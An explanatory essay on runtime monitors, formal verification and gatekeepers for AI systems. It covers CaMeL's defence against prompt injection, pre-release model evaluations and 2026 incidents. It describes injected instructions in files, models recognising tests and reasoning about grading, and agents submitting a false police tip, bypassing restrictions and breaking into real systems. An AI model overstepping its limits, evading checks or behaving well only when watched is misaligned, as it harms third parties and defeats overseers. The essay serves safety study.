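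The method starts with a safety proof for a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings. The model defines which commands the controller may give in each state and how the state can change before the next reading. ModelPlex turns these rules into arithmetic tests on measured values and proves that the model allows any change that passes. As long as the measurements are right and the tests pass, the safety proof applies to the actual flight.

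Take Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Suppose it is at position (0, 0) and flies east at 500 feet per second. A second later, the model puts it at (500, 0). If the radar can be wrong by up to 20 feet, a simplified test on the new position (x, y) is:

(x − 500)² + y² ≤ 20²

A reading of (495, 10) gives 25 + 100 = 125, which is below 400, so the test passes. It also passes if the intruder starts turning at 3 degrees per second, because the intruder moves only about 13 feet sideways in the first second, which gives about 171. A limit of 10 feet would catch the turn but would also raise a false alarm whenever the radar was wrong by more than 10 feet. It would be better to test the intruder's heading as well.

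A failed test means only that the proof no longer covers the flight, so the backup has to take over while it can still keep the aircraft safe. ModelPlex can therefore also derive a test that checks in advance whether the worst deviation within stated limits could cause harm before the next reading.

ModelPlex derives separate tests for the controller's commands and for the surroundings, and a proof can make only the tests of commands redundant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses a proof about the aircraft's motion to establish that any advice within certain limits is safe, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the network always stays within those limits. If the verifier succeeds and has accounted for rounding, the network's advice will always pass a runtime test. The test of the intruder's motion is still necessary because the proof relies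 on assumptions about that motion.

### Verifying while the system runs

When a proof for every possible state takes too long, a computer can instead verify the states the system is about to reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another. Besides its controller, the satellite has a second network, called a certificate, that assigns a number to each state. The number must be negative in every unsafe state, and the satellite's motion must never take it from zero or above to below zero. If both conditions hold everywhere, the satellite cannot reach an unsafe state from a safe start.

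Proving this for all states took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight units. For one with eight layers of 16 units, the verifier had not produced a result after two hours. The monitor calculates where the satellite could go in the next few seconds and checks the certificate only there. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

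The monitor finds violations in many more runs when it looks further ahead. With the certificate for which the full proof had failed, it found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The shorter lookahead isn't necessarily worse, since a faulty certificate can still be correct everywhere a particular satellite goes.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if the fail-safe needs h seconds and the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds, it is enough for the monitor to look h + 2ε seconds ahead. For the drone and the wall, that is 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 seconds. The proof requires every check to finish within ε seconds, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't guarantee. Checks take longest near the edge of the safe region, where a delay is most dangerous. The monitor also predicts the satellite's motion from a model, so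 it needs something like ModelPlex to detect when the model is wrong.

All these monitors depend on measurements, which increasingly come from neural networks too. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor for a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Under their rule, the network's confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames for any object within 30 metres that it has classified as a pedestrian. A tool generated the monitor from this rule, and the monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's processor time.

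The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. With so few drives, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent of drives, which would be intolerable if each alarm caused an emergency stop. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. This result probably overstates how well the monitor works, because Yang and Wang judged the detector's failures by the same rule that the monitor checks.

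In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because its data include which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another sensor to identify them.

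## Guarantees built around an AI model: Safeguarded AI and CaMeL

Each ACAS Xu network has a few hundred units and performs one narrow task, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters and nobody can write a specification for everything people ask of it. Some researchers therefore prove properties of the system around the model instead of the model itself. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded a design in which a verifier checks an AI's plans against a mathematical model of the world. Google DeepMind's CaMeL protects AI assistants from instructions that attackers hide in emails and files.

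### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes surrounding an AI with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

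Suppose an AI controls the pump and can save money by leaving it off until electricity gets cheaper. The tank holds 1,000 litres and contains 700. In the world model, between 0 and 40 litres flow in each minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. The verifier calculates the worst case for each plan:

pump off for 5 minutes: 700 + 5 × 40 = 900 litres, accepted
pump off for 10 minutes: 700 + 10 × 40 = 1,100 litres, rejected

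Verification does not depend on how the AI arrived at its plan, so the AI can be as large and opaque as its developers like.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, describes much harder specifications. One limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing. To calculate such a limit, the world model has to combine probabilities with ranges, such as the tank's inflow, where nobody knows how likely each value is.

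Dalrymple wanted frontier AI to do most of the work by helping experts write the world model and the specification, searching for proofs, and training a controller that is easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would confirm each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to audit the world model, including its limit on the inflow. Dalrymple called the resulting safeguard a *gatekeeper* because it lets an AI act only within limits people have agreed on.

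### The monitor and the backup

Suppose a storm raises the inflow to 70 litres a minute. The five-minute plan is still safe in the world model, but the real tank would reach 700 + 5 × 70 = 1,050 litres. A runtime monitor that measures the inflow could detect this within the first minute, when the tank contains at most 770 litres, and start the pump. The pump removes 60 litres a minute, so the level would still rise by 10 litres a minute, which leaves the operators 23 minutes to close a valve.

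In Dalrymple's plan, as in the Simplex architecture, a backup controller takes over when the verifier cannot prove that the main one is safe. The verifier can also run while the system is in use, as with the simulated satellite. Even if a team has proved a controller safe in advance, Dalrymple recommends monitoring the sensor readings and estimates that the proof relies on, to detect when the real environment differs from the modelled one.

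Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, keeps this monitoring as an additional layer of defence. For some physical systems, Ammann envisions engineers certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. Such a certificate depends on the monitor, as does the proof about the drone and the wall.

### From power grids to firewalls

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its original goal was to show that an AI behind a gatekeeper could perform better and more robustly than existing methods in at least one area, such as balancing a power grid. Dalrymple hoped success would persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In Dalrymple's model of their choices, they might agree if the approach took less than 15 years to develop and captured more than 5 per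 cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

AI then advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA had planned a competition to award a single organisation £18 million for machine-learning research from the beginning of 2026 to the end of the programme, but stopped it shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA moved the money to software tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs.

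In 2026 ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems, but first-round projects, such as one on the medicine supply chain, could finish. ARIA explained that progress in AI had disproved one of its hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper does much less good if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

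The programme now concentrates on security software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the funding at £20 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, enough for eight teams at most. On the funding page of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a separate team will attack each one. Dalrymple suggested one target, a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now cross the internet.

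A firewall handles messages in a defined format, so its environment is much easier to model than a power grid's. ARIA gave strategic reasons for the change and did not report that the gatekeeper had failed. But the cancelled round would have tried gatekeepers on real physical systems, so the original claim still has not had its main test. Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve.

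### Modelling the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs are the only path to controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. A more intelligent system may find a failure that tests missed, but no system can do what is mathematically impossible, so a valid proof would hold against any adversary. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people could have a powerful AI search for one and trust only the small program that checks it. Proposed applications include DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

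Andrew Dickson set out several objections in 2024. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols, which match the physical world only approximately. Before a rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed and, by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

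Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Measurement is also an obstacle. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson considers misinformation even harder to model, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

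Defenders replied that nobody had to simulate a human body. A synthesis machine could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it refuses every match. That is a proof about a program and its hardware, and it seems feasible. However, its specification is much narrower than "harmless", since a new pathogen that isn't on the list would pass.

A world model can also be cautious instead of exact. The verifier for the tank does not have to predict the weather if the engineers know a limit that the inflow never exceeds. But too much caution makes the system useless. If the engineers raised the limit to 150 litres a minute, the verifier would reject every plan, because even running the pump constantly could not prevent an overflow.

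Dalrymple's criteria for the programme's first applications avoided most of Dickson's difficult cases by excluding problems that scientists do not understand well, that are hard to measure, or whose outcomes change completely with tiny differences at the start. Power grids can meet these criteria, unlike the spread of a rumour. Dickson's objections are therefore strong against a promise that an AI will never harm anyone, but weaker against a limit on what a controller does to a well-understood machine.

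Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models of the world. AI has since written millions of lines of machine-checked proofs about software. The evidence on translating what people want into formal language is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do better. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become the main things that people have to audit as AI takes over the proofs.

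Dickson also asked how a buyer could tell that a machine has the same circuits as the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes. Ammann's plan treats this as an open problem. A paper certificate does not settle it, but hardware and software that can confirm their own identity may help.

### Guards that have to see

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, recommended a more conventional approach in 2024. Engineers traditionally require a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with several layers of simpler guards, some simple enough to assure by ordinary engineering. In a self-driving car, for instance, a guard might only check that the car can still stop before it reaches the vehicle in front.

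But the guard needs that vehicle's position, and finding it in a camera image usually takes another neural network. To reduce this dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different methods of perception, so that one mistake is less likely to affect them all. They also suggest limiting each method to narrow conditions, perhaps a dry motorway in daylight. Some trust in AI remains, because a guard cannot protect a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed.

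An AI that works only with emails and files is easier to guard. When it tries to send an email, the recipient's address is already text, so an ordinary program can compare it with a list.

### How CaMeL handles an email

An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools, for example to open files or send messages. The model receives the user's request and the contents of those files as text, so it may mistake an instruction in a file for one from the user. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. A common defence is a detector, often another AI model, that guesses whether a text is malicious. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different messages gets at least one past it with a probability of

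1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models instead of trying to judge the text. Simon Willison had proposed this division in 2023. The *planner* receives the user's request but not the contents of any file, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The *reader* extracts facts from files and emails but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

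Suppose a user writes, "Send Priya the draft contract. Her address is in the minutes of Monday's meeting." The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Open the minutes.
2. Have the reader find Priya's address in them.
3. Open the draft contract.
4. Email the contract to that address.

An attacker who can edit the minutes adds a sentence telling the AI to forward the user's whole inbox, and an ordinary agent might do it. In CaMeL, the reader processes the sentence but has no tool for sending anything, and none of the four steps accesses the inbox.

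The attacker can also do something subtler and replace Priya's address with another one. The four steps are still the right ones, but the last would now send the contract to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter attaches labels to every value:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The address | The minutes, through the reader | Everyone with access to the minutes |
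| The draft contract | The user's files | The user and Priya |

A value's labels carry over to anything the program computes from it, so a summary of the contract would have the same permitted readers as the contract. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, but unlike seL4's capabilities, they describe data and do not themselves grant access.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a *policy*, a rule written in ordinary code. Here the policy for emails might be that every recipient must be a permitted reader of the attachment, unless the user typed the address. The attacker's address fails this test, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. The guarantee is roughly:

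if the labels are right and the interpreter applies the policy to every tool call, the contract goes only to permitted readers, whatever the minutes contain.

Users can still override the policy when the interpreter prompts them. The guarantee also relies on an argument about the design rather than a machine-checked proof of the interpreter, so the interpreter is part of the trusted computing base.

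### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, and attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

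Some of the loss follows from the design. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list that a colleague emailed, the planner cannot write the steps because it is not allowed to see the list. This harmless request looks exactly like a prompt injection, since in both cases the instructions come from the data.

Blocking individual actions without fixing the plan first can reduce performance far more. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a runtime monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to their goals. CaMeL gives agents fewer opportunities to do this because its planner writes the steps before the agent reads any outside data. This study and CaMeL's evaluation used different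 benchmarks, though, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain.

### What the guarantee omits

One of AgentDojo's attacks plants text telling the agent to praise a particular hotel. CaMeL does not aim to stop this. If the user asks for a recommendation and the model that reads the text repeats the planted praise, every step follows the plan and no private data leaves the system, but the user gets bad advice. A false date in an email can reach a summary in the same way.

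Information can also leak without any forbidden message, much as it does through seL4's timing channels. Suppose a program runs a loop a secret number of times, and each pass loads a picture from an outside website. If the number is 7, the website's owner sees seven requests. No request contains the secret, so a policy that checks only the contents would allow them all. CaMeL has a stricter mode in which everything inside the loop inherits the label of the number that controls it. The policy can then block the requests, but it will also block harmless programs more often.

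People write the policies and assign the labels, and they can make mistakes. If a shared folder gives the whole company access to the contract, CaMeL will let the agent send it to anyone in the company. A policy that is too strict makes CaMeL keep asking the user for permission. Someone who has approved 50 harmless emails may approve the 51st without reading the address, like the Therac-25 operators who were used to pressing a key to continue.

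CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If the user pastes a paragraph from a website into that request, any instruction in the paragraph reaches the planner directly.

### Later designs for agents

Microsoft researchers introduced a related system, FIDES, in 2025. It labels data by how secret and how trustworthy they are, and its planner can choose new steps as results arrive. Untrusted text stays hidden in variables until the planner needs to read it. After that, the system treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too and restricts which tools it may use. FIDES allows more flexible plans than CaMeL does, but the agent can lose access to a tool partway through a task.

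Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case because they normally decide on each click after seeing the result of the last. In January 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues had a planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. An attacker could not add a new step, but could display a fake button or message that made the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues concluded that such agents need further protection against this kind of attack.

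*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) connects several kinds of runtime monitor to the same agent. In one example, an agent repairs a computer system after an incident and sends a report to someone outside the company. One monitor allows the repair only after a person has approved it and the agent has saved a recent copy of the system. Another checks where the report is going and what it contains. The agent's own statement that somebody approved the repair does not count as evidence, so the approval has to come from a trusted source.

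Each monitor receives only the information it needs, which protects private data, but withholding too much can cause errors. If the first monitor receives an approval without the incident it belongs to, it may accept yesterday's approval for today's repair. Ferrando proves that no monitor can give exact answers if it receives the same information in two situations that require different answers. It can only block both, which causes false alarms, or allow both.

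### The gate that has to keep running

Ferrando also states when a check at the tool calls, which acts as a *gate*, really prevents harm. The theorem is roughly that the agent's completed actions always satisfy the specification if:

1. every action that has an effect passes through the gate;
2. the gate handles one action at a time and knows what the agent has actually done so far;
3. the gate rejects every action that would violate the specification;
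4. a rejection, or a failure of the gate, stops the action.

The proof is short. Before the agent takes its first action, nothing has violated the specification. A rejected action changes nothing, and the gate releases an action only if the specification still holds afterwards. The specification therefore holds after any number of actions.

All four conditions apply to the gate as deployed, and ordinary engineering decisions can break them. A developer might add a new tool and forget to connect it to the gate. A team might avoid delays by letting actions through whenever the gate takes too long to respond. Handling two actions at once is also risky. Suppose an agent may spend £100 a day and makes two £60 payments at once. If the gate checks both before either has gone through, it checks each against the full £100 and allows both, for a total of £120.

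A gate can also block too much. If a monitor treats one forbidden attempt as a permanent violation, it will reject everything the agent does afterwards, so an attacker could disable an assistant with a single planted instruction. Ferrando suggests having the gate evaluate each new request against the completed actions and other relevant history, while a separate log records the rejected attempts.

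If a gate meets these conditions, a team can remove a detector used only to keep planted instructions from causing forbidden transfers. The gate stops the contract from reaching a stranger even if nobody recognises the attack in the minutes. If the detector also catches misleading hotel reviews, the guarantee does not justify removing it, because the gate lets those reviews through. The team also cannot remove the policy check itself, just as seL4 cannot stop looking up capabilities.

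## Frontier language models: evidence before release and monitoring in use

CaMeL restricts what an agent can do, whatever the model inside it produces. Most language models run without such a guarantee, so their developers depend on evidence about the model itself. Before release, they test what the model can do and how it behaves. After release, they run monitors such as *classifiers*, AI models that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. A company with good test results may leave out a classifier, as Anthropic did in October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time.

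### What each kind of evidence would have to show

A *capability rule-out* is a finding from pre-release tests that a model cannot do a given harmful thing well enough to matter. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a classifier that blocks requests for such help prevents no harm. This holds even if the model is badly behaved and its users are malicious, so a rule-out is the most promising substitute for a monitor. But it has to cover everything people will do with the model after release. They will find better prompts and connect the model to tools the testers didn't have, so a score just below the danger threshold is not enough.

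An *alignment assessment* examines how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, which documents the model's tests and safeguards, describes one. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, held 830 test conversations with Haiku 4.5, simulating the users and the tools' responses, and scored the results for problems such as deception and sabotage.

To replace a monitor, an assessment like this would have to reveal failures that are rare but still matter when millions of people use the model. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000. The probability that 830 ordinary conversations include at least one case is

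1 − 0.9999⁸³⁰ = 8 per cent.

If people have a million conversations a day with the model, the harmful behaviour occurs about 100 times a day. Auditors choose situations that provoke bad behaviour, so they should find it more often than this rate suggests, but nobody knows how much more often.

Rates this low are realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent, or one in 500,000. According to the digest, Anthropic still urged the model's early users not to deploy it unmonitored.

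*Interpretability* research examines the numbers inside a model to work out what they represent and how they produce its behaviour. It can reveal things that are not visible in conversations with the model. For example, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, and when they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. For such evidence to replace a monitor, researchers would have to show that they had found every mechanism that could lead to the harm the monitor is meant to catch. Current methods can find individual mechanisms but cannot show that none have been missed.

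Among networks resembling language models, proofs exist only for tiny ones. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The researchers used their understanding of the networks to find shorter proofs, which generally gave weaker limits. Trying every input is impossible for a chatbot, because a prompt of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A proof of a chatbot's safety would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer.

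All this evidence also becomes outdated. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and work change, so teams have to update their evidence and keep monitoring the agent after release. Of the 262 papers they surveyed, 105 deal mainly with evaluating behaviour and only 14 with whether the results stay valid over time.

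### Models that recognise a test

An alignment assessment supports a conditional claim, much as a proof does:

if the model behaves in use as it does in tests, it rarely does harm in use.

There is reason to doubt the condition because recent models often detect that they are being tested. After auditors filtered out unrealistic scenarios, Anthropic found clear signs of this in 9 per cent of Haiku 4.5's audit conversations, more than three times the rate for the larger Claude Opus 4.1. In an earlier version of the audit, without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was more than seven times Opus 4.1's.

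Another set of tests uses three scenarios that give a model the chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic did not count this as evidence of safety because the model so often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Bad behaviour would still have counted against the model.

Anthropic nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the awareness was hiding urgent problems. Its reasons were the interpretability audit of the similar Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities, and Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in deployment. A company has this last kind of evidence only if someone monitors the deployed model.

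Anthropic's broader case for its 2025 models also relies partly on monitoring data, alongside capability tests and audits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". If the company stopped monitoring because of this conclusion, it would lose part of the evidence for it.

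Models seem to be growing more aware of being tested. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, voiced much more of this awareness than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Upstox quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected a test, a "moderate effect" that Anthropic did not think was preventing the company from learning about important problems.

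One of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from a set of hard security problems. The model had to capture a piece of data called a flag, and OpenAI left a second flag in the testing software as bait. Sol went for the bait in most runs, but Astra never did. However, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it in at least half the runs. It may also have recognised the test in other runs without mentioning it. The result shows that Astra can leave the bait alone, but it is much weaker evidence of what Astra does when it believes nobody is grading it.

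More realistic tests help, such as the simulation described in OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, which was based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given its programming agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good evidence of an improvement, but Astra still received some flags, and OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

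Test awareness is less of a problem for tests meant to rule out a capability. A model can pass an alignment test by behaving well while someone watches, but a model that has the capability would have to hide it consistently across many tasks to pass a capability test.

### The safeguards that Haiku 4.5 did without

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it was assigning each new model an AI Safety Level (ASL) that determined which protections the model needed. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under the "more restrictive ASL-3".

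ASL-3 differs from ASL-2 mainly in requiring classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model. The classifiers check conversations as they happen and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the risks that Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) addresses. ASL-2 relies mostly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

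To justify the lower level, Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 five months earlier. These are some of the results:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Questions on scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
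| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Security challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Anthropic tested several versions of the model, including some that would help with any request, and reported results from the one that scored highest. This strengthens the rule-out, because a model that refuses a question can look less capable than it is. The software engineering score was well below the 50 per cent threshold for ASL-3. The policy set no threshold for the security challenges.

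The biology results were less clear-cut. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of the five main evaluations. It did better in the first long virology task, mainly because it scored higher on designing genetic sequences. But it did so badly at the same skill in the second task that Anthropic did not consider the ability robust. The fifth evaluation measured whether a model can get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' screening. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models on the one criterion that models were still far from meeting, but did not meet it reliably.

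All these tests were automated. Anthropic did not test whether people achieve more with the model's help, and it had no experts probe the model. It therefore argued that Sonnet 4 was safe enough without the ASL-3 safeguards and that Haiku 4.5 was about equally capable, so any mistake about Sonnet 4 would also apply to Haiku 4.5.

The system card reports that when testers asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, Haiku 4.5 gave extensive warnings followed by a theoretical outline, whereas the older Haiku 3.5 refused. Anthropic judged the outline far too general to be useful for causing harm, and planned to make future models refuse more consistently. Without an ASL-3 classifier, which might well have blocked the answer, safety depended on the model having too little knowledge to give a harmful answer.

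The decision was still reasonable because Anthropic measured the ability that the missing classifiers guard against, and Haiku 4.5 still had other monitors. In tests of prompt injection during computer use, the model resisted 72.2 per cent of attacks by itself and 92.4 per cent with a purpose-built classifier, so the classifier stopped nearly three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. For Sonnet 4.5, resistance rose only from 78.0 to 82.6 per cent, which means the classifier stopped about a fifth of such attacks, so a team cannot assume that a monitor will help one model as much as another.

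### A false murder tip

In July 2026 Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement about a real murder during one of Anthropic's tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer.

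The classifiers that Haiku 4.5 lacked would not have helped, since the tip had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Like the specification that let the pump stay off, these instructions omitted something Anthropic would surely have wanted to include.

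CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police hadn't known about it because their site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so a safeguard unrelated to AI testing prevented any harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A review that finds such a message weeks later comes too late to stop a detective from acting on it.

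Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts this and similar cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

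Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This complicates pre-release testing, because agents also need ordinary persistence to be useful.

Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House and began changing its training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also cut off live web access in all its internal tests. Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This reverses the usual argument for removing a monitor, because the models' access depends on evidence that the monitor works.

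### Safeguards switched off for tests

Testers often disable a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. They rely on the environment assumption that the model cannot reach anyone it could harm. This assumption failed several times in 2026.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As usual in such tests, Claude was running without the released models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

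The incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and in August these revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

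In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security challenge on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests.

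Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment's boundaries, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the check on the pump's reading, it tests the environment assumption directly. It would probably not have blocked the murder tip, because the model was meant to have web access and only used a form there.

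### More monitoring for a better-aligned model

Similarly, OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported that the model was better aligned than Sol and that the company was broadly deploying monitoring for misalignment. These are consistent in OpenAI's account, which treats alignment as the main way to prevent bad behaviour and monitoring as a way to see how models actually behave and where to improve them. A monitor used this way is still valuable even if it rarely blocks anything.

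OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Earlier that month, outside testers had reported gaps in the company's internal monitoring. The current system starts with probes that read signals inside the model, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, and then people who respond.

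Monitoring during training and evaluations matters because models can act on real systems while people are still testing them. The usual division between static assurance before release and monitoring afterwards no longer fits such models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore combines alignment training, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training onwards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits together, and explains where each falls short.

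### What classifiers cost

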